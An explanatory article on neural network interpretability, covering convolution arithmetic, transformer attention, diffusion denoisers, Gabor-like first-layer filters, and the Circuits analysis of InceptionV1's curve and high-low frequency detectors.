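# Interpreting convolutional filters and transformer internals

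## What is there to inspect in a convolutional network, a transformer and a diffusion model?

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks get from their inputs to their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, with constants learned from data. Convolutional networks are the classic design for images. Transformers, introduced in 2017, underlie today's large language models and much of image processing. Diffusion models generate images and video using convolutions, transformer layers or both. Researchers can view the first layer of a convolutional network as a set of small pictures and make some sense of it. Most of the matrices inside a transformer can't be interpreted this way, so researchers usually study what a transformer computes while it runs.

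That contrast depends on the difference between weights and activations. Weights are numbers, fixed by training, that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. Activations are the values the network computes on a particular input. For example, suppose a unit receives two inputs, *a* and *b*, and outputs max(0, 2*a* − 3*b*). Its weights are 2 and −3. If *a* is 5 and *b* is 1, the activation is 7. If the inputs swap values, the sum is −13 and the activation is 0. The max(0, ·) step is a common nonlinearity called a ReLU. Without some nonlinearity between them, a stack of such layers would be equivalent to a single layer.

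### Convolution

A convolutional layer slides a small array of weights, the filter, across its input and computes one weighted sum at each position. For a greyscale image *X* and a filter *K*, the output at row *i* and column *j* is

$$H_{i,j} = u + \sum_{a=-\Delta}^{\Delta}\;\sum_{b=-\Delta}^{\Delta} K_{a,b}\,X_{i+a,\,j+b}$$

where *u* is a constant (the bias) and Δ sets the size of the window. With Δ = 1 the filter is 3×3 and holds nine weights.

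Suppose each of the filter's three rows is (−1, 0, 1) and the bias is zero. On an image patch whose rows are all (10, 10, 90), dark on the left and bright on the right, each row contributes (−1 × 10) + (0 × 10) + (1 × 90) = 80, and the three rows add up to 240. If the rows are reversed to (90, 10, 10), the output is −240. A uniform patch gives 0, and so does a horizontal edge, because the left and right pixels in each row are equal and cancel. The filter therefore detects vertical edges, and a reader can work that out from the nine weights without running the network.

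Such filters can be learned instead of designed by hand. *Convolutions for Images*, part of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, applies an even smaller edge detector, the pair (1, −1), to a 6×8 test image, then trains a randomly initialised filter to reproduce the output. After ten training steps, the filter in one run was about (1.04, −0.93). Networks trained on photographs also learn edge filters, along with striped filters that resemble the Gabor functions used in visual neuroscience.

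(Strictly speaking, the formula above is a cross-correlation. A mathematician's convolution flips the filter first. Training chooses the values either way, so the layer can compute the same things, but the unflipped version is handier for inspection because the filter lines up with the patch of image it multiplies.)

A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position. Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* derives this design from a layer in which every output has its own weight for every pixel. Such a layer would need 10¹² weights to map a 1000×1000 image to a grid of the same size. The next step is to require translation equivariance, which means that shifting the image shifts the output by the same amount. Lighting up a pixel's neighbour instead of the pixel itself must then produce the same response, moved over by one step. This can hold for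 every pixel only if each weight depends solely on the offset between input and output, which leaves about four million weights. Requiring each output to depend only on nearby pixels cuts the number to nine for a 3×3 window. Those nine numbers completely describe what the layer does at every position away from the image's borders, which the argument ignores.

### Channels

Real layers have several inputs and outputs at each position. A colour photograph has three channels, for red, green and blue, and a filter needs a separate slice of weights for each of them. The layer multiplies each slice with its own channel and adds the results into one output map. To detect many patterns at once the layer has many filters, each of which produces one output channel. The full set of weights is therefore a four-dimensional array, with axes for output channel, input channel, height and width:

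$$H_{o,i,j} = u_o + \sum_{c}\sum_{a}\sum_{b} K_{o,c,a,b}\,X_{c,\,i+a,\,j+b}$$

*A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) illustrates a convolution with two input channels and three output channels, which needs a 3×2×3×3 array, or 54 weights. A 3×3 layer that turns a colour image into 64 channels has 1,728 weights and 64 biases. A second 3×3 layer that turns those 64 channels into another 64 has 36,864 weights, and each of its filters is a stack of 64 slices. The three slices of a first-layer filter correspond to red, green and blue, so the filter can be shown as a colour picture. Each slice of a second-layer filter corresponds to whatever one of the first layer's channels responds to.

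Outputs of deeper layers also depend on larger regions of the image. In a stack of two 3×3 layers, each output of the second depends on a 5×5 region, called its receptive field. Further layers enlarge the receptive field until it may cover the whole image.

A channel can often be interpreted as responding to one property, such as "vertical edges" or "fur", but nothing in training guarantees this. Training makes the channels useful together. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* cautions that an edge may therefore correspond to a direction in channel space, meaning a particular combination of channels, rather than to a single channel. Researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input that the network represents, whether by one unit or by a direction.

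### The transformer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer as a machine translation system. It starts by cutting text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looking up a learned vector for each one. In their base model that vector has 512 entries. Every later layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream: at any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far. (They leave out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which complicates the algebra more than the picture.)

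Layers alternate between two types. An attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what a position is looking for, the key what a position has to offer, and the value what it will pass on if chosen. The head takes the dot product of one position's query with the keys of the others and divides by the square root of the keys' length *d*. A softmax function then turns these scores into positive shares that sum to 1, and the head averages the values in those proportions:

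$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

If a token's scaled scores against two positions are 2 and 0, the shares are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the result is mostly the first position's value. A fourth matrix maps that result back to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds it to the stream. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer, each with vectors of 64 entries. In a language model that predicts the next token, a mask stops each position from drawing on later ones.

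The full table of shares, with one row per position, is the head's attention pattern. Much of the literature calls its entries "attention weights", but they are activations, which change with every input. The head's weights are its four matrices.

The other type of layer is the MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix to widen it from 512 entries to 2,048, applies a ReLU, and multiplies by a second matrix to bring it back to 512. Fourfold widening is still typical. Vaswani and colleagues note that this is equivalent to two convolutions with a kernel of size 1. Like a convolutional layer, the MLP reuses the same weights at every position, but its matrices have no height or width axis, so they can't be displayed as small images.

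To process images, a transformer needs only a different input step. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut a picture into square patches, flatten each into a list of numbers, and multiply the list by a learned matrix to get a token vector. With 16×16 patches, a 224×224 colour image becomes 196 tokens, each starting out as 768 pixel values. The model adds a learned position vector to every token, and the rest is a standard transformer. At the start of training, the position vectors hold no information about which patches are adjacent. The network has to learn the spatial relations between patches, whereas a convolutional network has neighbourhoods built into each layer.

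### The diffusion model

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many small steps. The approach took its current form with Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Generation begins with an array of pure random noise. At each step the network receives the current noisy image *x* and the step number *t*, and predicts the noise ε in the image. The program then subtracts a portion of that prediction and usually mixes in a little fresh noise. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) gives the original update rule, which in simpler notation is

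$$x_{t-1} = a_t\,\bigl(x_t - b_t\,\varepsilon(x_t, t)\bigr) + s_t\,z$$

Here *z* is the fresh noise, and *a*, *b* and *s* are numbers that a preset schedule supplies for each step. Only the noise predictor ε has trained weights. Those weights stay the same at every step but the activations change, so a full record of generating one image contains activations from many passes through the network.

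This procedure does not require a particular design for the denoiser. Ho and colleagues used a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image through a series of layers and then expands it again. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) introduced the diffusion transformer and showed that a transformer could replace the U-Net and produce better images. According to *oboro* (2025), mainstream image generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL relied on U-Nets until about 2023, and newer systems such as Stable Diffusion 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora use transformers. The U-Nets in those older generators also contained attention layers, so they were not purely convolutional.

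Most of these systems also work on compressed images instead of pixels. A separate network, the encoder, compresses training images into smaller arrays called latents. The denoiser learns to work on these latents, and a decoder turns the finished latent into a picture. *Generative Models* (2026) reports that nearly all large image and video generators now work this way. In an example from *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a 256×256 image, stored as 196,608 numbers, becomes a 32×32 latent with four channels, or 4,096 numbers. The first layer of such a denoiser therefore receives latent channels instead of red, green and blue ones.

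### Two ways to study a network

A researcher can read a network's weights or record its activations. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) observe in *Formulation*, course notes on interpretability, that most methods use activations, running the model on inputs and analysing what it computes. The weights are the same whatever the input, so a correct account of them would cover even inputs that nobody thought to try. A weight of 0.7 between two units means little, though, until one knows what the units respond to. Activations give more direct evidence of this, but only for the inputs the researcher chose.

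In practice, researchers often study activations and weights together. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier. They worked out what its units respond to, partly by collecting the photographs that activated each unit most and partly by feature visualisation, which optimises an image to activate a chosen unit or direction strongly. Once they knew what the units responded to, they could interpret the weights between them.

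Researchers first developed activation methods for the deep layers of convolutional networks, before transformers existed. Past the first layer, a filter's slices no longer correspond to colours, so researchers needed another way to find out what its inputs and outputs represented. The use of these methods on transformers is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the transformer's architecture makes its weights hard to read.

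## Why can first-layer filters be read as pictures?

A first-layer filter can be shown as a small colour picture because it has one slice of weights for each of the red, green and blue channels. Weights can be negative but screen colours can't, so a display program rescales the weights, usually with zero as mid-grey. A reddish spot then marks a place where red light raises the response. *Visualizing Weights*, an article from the project that produced *Zoom In*, notes that researchers often publish these pictures but seldom look at the weights of any other layer.

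### The filter as its own best stimulus

Write the filter and a patch of image as two lists of numbers, *w* and *x*. Leaving out the bias, the response is the dot product *w·x*, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how large it can be:

$$w\cdot x \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|x\|$$

Here ‖·‖ is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The two sides are equal only if *x* is a positive multiple of *w* (or if one of them is zero). So among all patches with the same norm, the one that produces the largest response looks just like the filter. The bias adds the same amount to every response and a ReLU never reverses the order of two responses, so neither changes which patch this is.

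Take the vertical-edge filter whose three rows are (−1, 0, 1), with a norm of √6, or about 2.45. Used as a patch, it gives a response of 6. A sharp step with rows (−1, −1, 1), scaled to the same norm, gives 4.9. A single bright pixel in the right-hand column, again with that norm, gives 2.45. (Pixels can be negative here because networks usually receive images with the average subtracted, so −1 means darker than average.)

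Without the equal-norm condition, a poorly matching patch could produce a larger response than a better match by having more contrast. If each pixel may instead range from −1 to 1, the best patch sets every pixel to one of those limits according to the sign of its weight, which gives a hard-edged version of the filter.

A patch can also produce a strong response without looking like the filter. A filter with an 11×11 colour window reduces 363 numbers to one, so the patch can change in 362 independent ways without changing the response.

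### Edges and colours

The best-known pictures of this kind come from AlexNet, the 2012 network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton that made convolutional networks the standard in computer vision. Its first layer has 96 filters of size 11×11×3. Many of them are patches of parallel light and dark stripes that fade out towards the edges of the window, which is roughly the shape of a Gabor function:

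$$g(p,q)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{p^2+\gamma^2q^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi p}{\lambda}+\varphi\right)$$

*p* is the distance across the stripes and *q* is the distance along them. The exponential makes the pattern fade at a rate set by σ and γ, and the cosine produces stripes that repeat every λ pixels. The phase φ determines whether the centre falls on a light stripe, a dark stripe or a boundary between them. Rotating the axes gives the other orientations.

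Most of AlexNet's other filters respond to colour and vary slowly across the window. The designers split the network across two graphics processors, with 48 first-layer filters on each. *Branch Specialization* recounts that black-and-white Gabor filters formed on one processor and the colour filters on the other, although nobody had assigned them. *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* found that the colour-responsive units in this layer are broadly tuned to two directions in colour space.

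InceptionV1's first layer also consists mostly of Gabor and colour-contrast filters, but they look messier than those of other networks. This is probably because InceptionV1 predates some techniques that make deep networks easier to train, so its first layer received a weak training signal. Its Gabor filters tend to come in pairs, each the negative of the other. *The Shape of Events* (2026) sorts the 64 first-layer filters of ResNet-34, another convolutional classifier, into the same two families, Gabor-like edge detectors and filters that change smoothly from one colour to a nearly complementary one.

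Some filters fit neither description. *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) fitted Gabor functions to a network's early filters and found several with more complex shapes. Still, Gabor functions seem to cover most of what a network needs at this stage. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) restricted filters to Gabor functions, and the resulting networks came close to standard accuracy on several datasets and sometimes exceeded it.

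Separately trained networks are more alike in the families of filters they learn than in the details of those filters. *Convergent Learning* (2015) compared four networks and found that the most active edge filter was horizontal in two and vertical in the other two.

### The resemblance to visual cortex

Neuroscientists were using Gabor functions long before AlexNet to describe simple cells, which respond to edges and bars at particular orientations in the primary visual cortex. *Unveiling the Unseen* (Babaiee, Kiasari et al., 2024) notes that derivatives of a difference between two Gaussian bumps fit these cells even better. The filters therefore resemble a general shape that several formulas can describe.

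The resemblance to simple cells is also imperfect because the cells do not respond linearly. Doubling an image's contrast doubles a linear filter's response, whereas a cell's response levels off. Adding stripes at right angles to the preferred ones weakens a cell's response but hardly changes a linear filter's, because the filter's response to the added stripes is close to zero. *Autoencoding sensory substitution* (2019) cites both points from a critique by Azzopardi and others.

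The likeness between brains and networks is weak evidence that both found the best first step for recognising objects, because similar filters can arise without any recognition task. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) describes earlier work that obtained oriented, colour-opponent edge filters by applying independent component analysis, a statistical method for finding independent sources of variation, to natural images.

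Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, tested the idea on convolutional networks directly. They took the principal components of image patches, which are a set of basic patterns *uᵢ* running from smooth to finely striped, and measured how strongly a layer's *K* filters respond to each:

$$e_i^2=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w_k\cdot u_i)^2$$

The energy profile is the list of *eᵢ* values. In trained networks it peaks at stripes of medium width. For one architecture trained on small photographs, profiles from different random starts had a correlation of 0.99 and were almost unrelated to the profiles before training. But training on random labels, which carry no information about objects, produced much the same profile (correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 across three datasets). Deep networks also performed about as well with the first layer frozen at its random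 starting values as they did when it was trained.

Chowers and Weiss attribute the profile to the statistics of images and to gradient descent, the standard training procedure. For a simplified linear network they derive, up to a constant and a small leftover from the random start,

$$e_i \;\propto\; \frac{\bigl|1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t\bigr|}{\lambda_i}$$

where λᵢ is the strength of pattern *i* in the training images, η the learning rate and *t* the number of training steps. For strong patterns, which in photographs are the smooth ones, the numerator is close to 1 and the sensitivity falls as 1/λᵢ. For weak patterns it is about *ηtλᵢ²*, so the sensitivity grows with λᵢ. The peak lies between the two. With suitable values of *t*, the formula's correlation with the profiles of real, nonlinear networks was about 0.9 or higher. The theory assumes that labels are unrelated to the strength of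 any single pattern. When the researchers broke that assumption by assigning labels according to one pattern's strength, the profiles for true and random labels stopped matching, as predicted.

This explains which frequencies the first layer responds to, but not why an individual filter looks like an edge. Replacing the filters with suitable mixtures of each other (any rotation of the set works) doesn't change the energy profile, and the mixtures needn't look like edges.

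### The vision transformer as a test case

The first matrix in a vision transformer, the patch embedding, multiplies pixels, so the weights for each of its outputs also form a small colour picture. Vision transformers have no convolutional layers in the usual sense, but *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that the patch embedding is equivalent to a single convolution whose stride (the distance between successive windows) equals the window's width, so the windows tile the image without overlapping.

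Dosovitskiy and colleagues displayed the leading principal components of these filters in a model with 32×32 patches and described the components as plausible basis functions for a low-dimensional representation of the fine structure within a patch. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) shows 28 of these components beside AlexNet's 96 filters and reports that the components also have oriented structure, but spread over more of the window.

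AlexNet's pictures show individual filters, while the transformer's show principal components, each combining many filters, so the two are not fully comparable. Individual outputs mean less in the transformer because no ReLU follows the embedding and later matrices can recombine its outputs freely. Principal components may also look more orderly than the filters they are computed from. Chowers and Weiss cite a finding that, in networks trained on random labels, the principal components of the first-layer filters match those of the image patches, and that the patches' components are regular, stripe-like patterns. Something similar could hold for patch embeddings.

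Graham, El-Nouby and colleagues (2021), in *LeViT*, got a more direct view by multiplying the patch embedding by the query, key and value matrices of the first attention layer. The resulting filters map pixels to individual attention heads. In DeiT, a vision transformer trained on a comparatively small dataset, these filters resemble Gabor functions. Some heads specialise in slowly varying colour and others in fine greyscale detail, much like AlexNet's two halves.

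A transformer's first-layer filters are smooth even though its patches don't overlap. When windows do overlap, neighbouring weights receive nearly the same training signal and so end up similar. Graham and colleagues think data augmentation is the likely cause in transformers, because showing the network slightly shifted copies of each image during training has a similar effect.

A filter can act directly on pixels and still have no recognizable pattern. Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021) show this in *MLP-Mixer*, whose network has the same type of patch embedding but uses small feed-forward networks in place of attention. It learned Gabor-like filters at every model size tested with 32×32 patches, but with 16×16 patches most of the filters had no clear structure, though each was still a linear function of pixels and just as easy to display. *Patches Are All You Need?* (2022) reports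 more structure in the patch embedding of ConvMixer, which uses convolutions after that embedding, but some of its filters also looked like noise. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the clearer structure to the convolutions.

Tolstikhin and colleagues also trained a Mixer on scrambled images, shuffling the patches and the pixels within each patch the same way for every image. It learned just as well as on normal images, while a convolutional ResNet did much worse. A filter learned from the scrambled images would presumably look like static until someone undid the scrambling, although it would do the same job. A patch embedding treats the pixels of a patch as a plain list, so any smoothness in its filters must come from the images and the training.

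Vision transformers also don't always need readable filters. In *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Chen, Xie and He (2021) froze the patch embedding at random values while training without labels. Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points, depending on the learning rate, because training became more stable. A random matrix with 768 inputs and 768 outputs normally preserves all the information in a patch, so later layers can still use it. Freezing the embedding doesn't always help. *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2022) got better results from a learned embedding in a small model, and freezing the layer lowered accuracy in *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026).

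First-layer filters can be read as pictures mainly because they act directly on pixels. This lets their weights form a picture, and it means the picture shows the stimulus that the filter responds to most strongly. A fully connected layer applied to a whole photograph would also have both properties, with one large picture per unit, but a convolutional first layer applied to compressed latents would not. Convolution keeps the pictures few and small, and overlapping windows encourage smoothness. The ReLU that usually follows gives each channel some significance of its own, but it isn't part of convolution. Whether the picture shows anything recognisable depends on the training images and on details such as patch size, as the Mixer's filters demonstrate.

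### What the picture leaves out

A picture of a filter doesn't show how the rest of the network uses the filter's output. It also may not show how active the filter is, because programs often rescale each filter separately for display, which makes weak and strong filters look alike. In *Convergent Learning*, the average activations of units in the same layer differed by a factor of ten to a hundred or more.

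Suppose a first layer contains the vertical-edge filter and its negative, each followed by a ReLU. If the edge filter's weighted sum on some patch is *r*, the two channels output max(0, *r*) and max(0, −*r*). A second-layer unit that adds them gets |*r*|, so it responds to a vertical edge whichever side is darker. InceptionV1's second layer contains units of roughly this type, which neuroscientists would compare to complex cells in the visual cortex. A unit that subtracts the second channel from the first gets *r*, so it still distinguishes the two directions. A third unit might give both channels negative weights and respond only where vertical edges are absent. The picture of the edge filter is the same in all three cases, but the second layer's weights differ, and those weights multiply channels instead of colours.

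## How can the filters of deeper convolutional layers be read?

*Visualizing Weights* describes three barriers to reading the filters of hidden layers. First, a weight means little until someone knows what the units it connects respond to. Second, important connections often run across two or more layers, so no single array of weights contains them. Third, there are a great many weights. Even a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels, small by modern standards, has 4,096 slices of 3×3 weights.

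Most of the methods for overcoming these barriers come from Circuits, a series of articles published in the online journal Distill in 2020 and 2021. Circuits tried to reverse engineer InceptionV1 from its weights.

### Labelling both ends of a weight

The Circuits papers usually label units with their feature visualisations. *Visualizing Weights* compares these images to variable names in a program. A good name makes code much easier to follow, though it doesn't prove that the code does what the name suggests.

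To read a unit's weights, a researcher fixes its output channel *o* and picks the input channels with the largest weights to it. Also fixing one of those input channels, *c*, reduces the four-dimensional array *K* to a grid of height and width. The researcher plots this grid next to the labels for *c* and *o*. If the weight in the upper left corner is large and positive, activity in channel *c* at the upper left of the window raises the unit's output.

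We can also divide the same array by position. At each position in the window, the weights from all the input channels define a direction, which we can turn into an image with feature visualisation. For one car detector in InceptionV1, the images show car windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones. This gives a quick overview of a filter, but it fails if the unit responds to several very different things at the same position, because one image has to represent them all.

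If a unit's label were wrong, every weight connected to that unit would be misinterpreted, so the labels were checked in several ways. For example, photographs alone left it unclear whether one unit detected dog heads or only snouts. The unit's optimised image combined a snout, eyes and fur in a head-like arrangement, which suggested that it detected dog heads.

Once units are labelled, the weights between them can make sense well past the early layers. Olah and colleagues traced the detection of dog heads through four layers of InceptionV1. The network has separate units for heads facing left and heads facing right, with negative weights between the two pathways. Later units have positive weights from both pathways and so respond to a head facing either way. The positions of the weights also fit the animal's shape, since a unit for a head with a neck has positive weights from head detectors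 only on the side where the head belongs. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) tested part of this account by removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks, and the network then misclassified animals that faced right.

### Grouping the input channels

Many input channels do similar jobs for a given unit, so a reader can often treat them as a group. The Circuits authors found the groups with non-negative matrix factorisation. They arrange the weights as a matrix *W* with one column per input channel and one row for every combination of output unit and position, and then approximate it as a product of two smaller matrices:

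$$W \approx S\,C, \qquad C \ge 0$$

Each row of *C* is a group of input channels, and the matching column of *S* is the spatial pattern in which the units use that group. Only *S* may contain negative numbers.

Suppose a unit's window has three positions: left, centre and right. Two input channels respond to fine texture and have weights (2, 0, −2) and (1, 0, −1). A third responds to smooth areas and has weights (−2, 0, 2). Two groups reproduce all nine weights exactly. One combines the fine-texture channels in the ratio 2:1, with the pattern (1, 0, −1), and the other contains the smooth channel, with the opposite pattern. The unit therefore responds to fine texture on the left and smoothness on the right. Without the restriction on *C*, one group would be enough, but it would represent fine texture minus smoothness, which is harder to label.

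InceptionV1 contains units much like this one. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen of them in the network's fourth layer. They respond when one side of their receptive field is finely textured and the other is smooth, as often happens where an in-focus object meets a blurred background. The researchers had not expected to find such units.

The detectors could have got their orientation in at least two ways. They might have inherited it from lower units that already compared two sides of a patch, or created it by arranging orientation-free texture detectors side by side. Factorising the weights of six detectors gave one group of channels for fine texture and one for smooth areas. In tests on artificial patterns, each group responded to the expected range of frequencies, mostly regardless of orientation, so the orientation comes from how the detectors arrange these inputs.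 Even a lower unit with its own orientation seems to contribute only as a detector of fine texture.

InceptionV1 passes its channels through a narrow layer just before this point, which might by itself make the weights easy to factorise. But similar pairs of groups also appear in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a ResNet, including networks without that narrow layer. This makes it more likely that the two groups reflect something the networks learned.

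With three groups, a program can show the spatial patterns in red, green and blue, turning a deep filter into a small colour picture, although each colour stands for a learned mixture of channels. These pictures are useful for spotting oddities. For instance, the filters of the final layers consist of horizontal bands in networks that average over all positions after the last convolution.

Grouping channels has two drawbacks. A ReLU acts on each channel separately, so calculations on a group only approximate the network's. Different units also get different groups, which makes it hard to combine the readings into an account of a whole layer.

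### Multiplying layers together

When a connection runs through an intermediate layer, a researcher can multiply the two sets of weights and add up the results over every route. The Circuits authors call the products expanded weights. If *K*⁽¹⁾ leads from input channel *c* to intermediate channel *m*, and *K*⁽²⁾ leads from *m* to output *o*, then

$$E_{o,c}(d)=\sum_{m}\sum_{a} K^{(2)}_{o,m}(a)\;K^{(1)}_{m,c}(d-a)$$

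where *a* and *d* are offsets in the image, each with a horizontal and a vertical part. Two 3×3 layers give a 5×5 grid of expanded weights. In practice researchers usually get the same numbers by computing the gradient of the output with respect to the earlier layer, after replacing each nonlinear step with its closest linear equivalent.

Expanded weights are often useful in InceptionV1 because many of its larger filters come after a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels to save computation. The channels in these bottlenecks are often polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things, so it's easier to skip them and read the weights from the wider layer before. Expansion can also reveal a simple pattern behind a complicated one. One unit in the fifth layer has its strongest weights from a set of detectors that distinguish black and white from colour. Expanding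 its weights one layer further back shows that these connections together respond to an absence of colour in the centre of the window.

The formula leaves out the ReLU between the layers, and sometimes the ReLU is essential. Boundary detectors in InceptionV1's fifth layer respond to a change in texture whichever side is the finer one. Let *L* and *R* be the amounts of fine texture on the left and right. A simplified version of the circuit has two high-low frequency detectors and a boundary unit that adds them:

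$$\max(0,\,L-R)+\max(0,\,R-L)=|L-R|$$

If fine texture appears only on the left (*L* = 1, *R* = 0), the boundary unit outputs 1. But without the ReLUs, the sum is (*L* − *R*) + (*R* − *L*), which is always zero, so both expanded weights are zero. The same happens to a unit that adds the outputs of an edge filter and its negative.

*Visualizing Weights* shows this cancellation in a real unit, a detector of vertical boundaries. A texture unit two layers back strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors that feed into the boundary detector, yet the expanded weights between the texture unit and the boundary detector are almost zero. A reader who saw only those weights would conclude that the two units were unrelated.

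The article suggests fixes such as finding the largest gradient that any input can produce between the two units, or computing the gradient on particular images and sorting the results into cases. These would distinguish a missing connection from two strong connections that cancel out. But they also depend on which intermediate units are active, so they require more than the weights.

### How InceptionV1 detects curves

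*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), the most thorough study in the Circuits work, first examines how ten curve-detecting units in the fifth layer behave. Each unit responds most strongly to curves at one orientation and less as the curve rotates away from it. Together, the ten units cover the full circle apart from some gaps, which units that respond to two orientations help to fill. Simple drawings of curves could raise a unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs.

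One author also sorted more than 800 images by eye, without seeing how strongly they activated the unit under study. The images that activated it most were nearly all curves. Images that activated it weakly were far more common, and a smaller share of them were curves. With each image weighted by its activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the total. Some of the rest were mislabelled, as a closer look at what had activated the unit often revealed a faint curve that the labeller had missed.

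The weights show how the units come to respond this way. Edge filters in the first layers feed units that respond to rough lines, and these feed detectors of lines and small curves. The fourth layer contains early curve detectors, which supply much of the input to the ten units in the fifth. Olah and colleagues plotted the 5×5 grid of weights from an early detector to a later one with the same orientation. The positive weights form an arc shaped like the curve the later unit detects, and the weights around the arc are close to zero or slightly negative. The later unit therefore responds when the early detector is active at many points along the arc, which happens when short pieces of curve line up into a longer one.

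For an early detector with the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. If the early detector's orientation is only slightly different, the weights are larger at the end of the arc where its own curve fits better. The early detectors also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, which the units in the fifth layer do not, and the negative weights probably help to remove that response. (These 5×5 grids are themselves expanded weights. They multiply out a bottleneck and ignore its ReLU.)

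The pattern of weights rotates with the curve that each unit responds to most strongly, so a reader who understands one of the ten units more or less understands them all. The same is true of many of the line and edge detectors in earlier layers. Rohin Shah of DeepMind, summarising the work in the Alignment Newsletter, says this reduces the effort needed to understand the detectors about fifty-fold.

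To test whether they had understood the weights, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built an artificial version of the circuit in *Curve Circuits*, setting its weights from their explanation instead of by training. According to Olah, this network covers hundreds of units over five layers, and a small Python program filled in the weights. Shah says that it has around 50,000 parameters and that its author set them without looking at the trained network. The researchers then showed both sets of curve detectors artificial curves of many radii and orientations, and the handwritten units responded in approximately the same way as the trained ones.

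This is better evidence than a plausible diagram, because units built from a mistaken account of the weights probably wouldn't have worked. It shows that the algorithm is sufficient to detect curves, but not that the trained network does nothing else. The comparison used clean drawings, and Shah notes that the handwritten detectors are less robust to colour and texture than the trained units. The explanation therefore covers the geometry of curve detection but leaves out some of what makes the trained units work on photographs.

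The researchers expected to understand the curve family in a week, but it took them months. They say a family's basic function is usually clear at a glance and that most of the time went into details, which is somewhat encouraging for extending the method. Still, Shah points out that 50,000 parameters is far fewer than the billions in a large language model.

### Filters that act on a single channel

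Some convolutional networks use depthwise convolutions, whose filters can be displayed one at a time at any depth because each channel has its own single-slice filter, or kernel, and the channels aren't added together. A pointwise (1×1) convolution then mixes the channels at each position. With *C* input and output channels and *k*×*k* filters, a standard layer needs *k*²*C*² weights, while the depthwise and pointwise pair needs *k*²*C* + *C*². For 7×7 filters and 96 channels, that is 451,584 weights against 13,920. Designers adopted this arrangement to reduce computation, and the viewable kernels were a side effect.

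Babaiee and colleagues collected more than a million trained 5×5 depthwise kernels, and as many 7×7 ones, from a range of image classifiers. For each size, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, to reduce each kernel to a single number. They then decoded numbers across the possible range, which gave a continuous series of shapes, and picked out ten by eye. Some have a positive centre and a negative surround, some resemble the slope or curvature of such a bump, and some look like crosses. Each shape occurs along with its negative.

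They matched 98 per cent of the 7×7 kernels to the decoded shapes in a small version of ConvNeXt V2, a recent convolutional classifier, about 80 per cent in two other designs, HorNet and MogaNet, and 57 per cent in ConvMixer. They counted a kernel as a match if its correlation with the nearest shape was above 0.7. This is fairly lenient, since at that level the shape accounts for only about half of the variation in the kernel, but a random 7×7 pattern would still be very unlikely to match so well.

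The shapes appear at every depth. In ConvNeXt V2, centre-surround kernels dominate the early layers. Crosses become more common in later layers and make up nearly all of the recognisable kernels in the last one. Nobody has a firm explanation for the crosses.

Babaiee and colleagues also drew random slices from standard convolutional networks and found no visible structure in them. The neat arcs in InceptionV1 need not contradict this, because they did not come from a random sample. The Circuits work plotted the strongest connections between related units that had already been labelled, and most slices in a standard layer are not of that kind. Filter size may also matter, since many standard networks use 3×3 filters, which have little room for a pattern. The autoencoder also fitted 3×3 depthwise kernels poorly, although a different clustering method found similar shapes among them.

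*The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, by Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, reports that deep depthwise filters stay general across datasets and do not become specific to particular classes. *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025) reduces the list of shapes further, to eight kernels, and finds that most trained kernels are rescaled copies of one of the eight, with a constant added. Networks using only these eight kernels, with their values frozen, reached more than 80 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

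In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) then replaced the eight filters with textbook formulas. One is a Gaussian blur and another sharpens the image. The other six measure the difference between neighbouring positions, two symmetrically about the centre of the window and four slightly to one side. A reduced ConvNeXt V2 using the formulas was almost as accurate as one with trained kernels.

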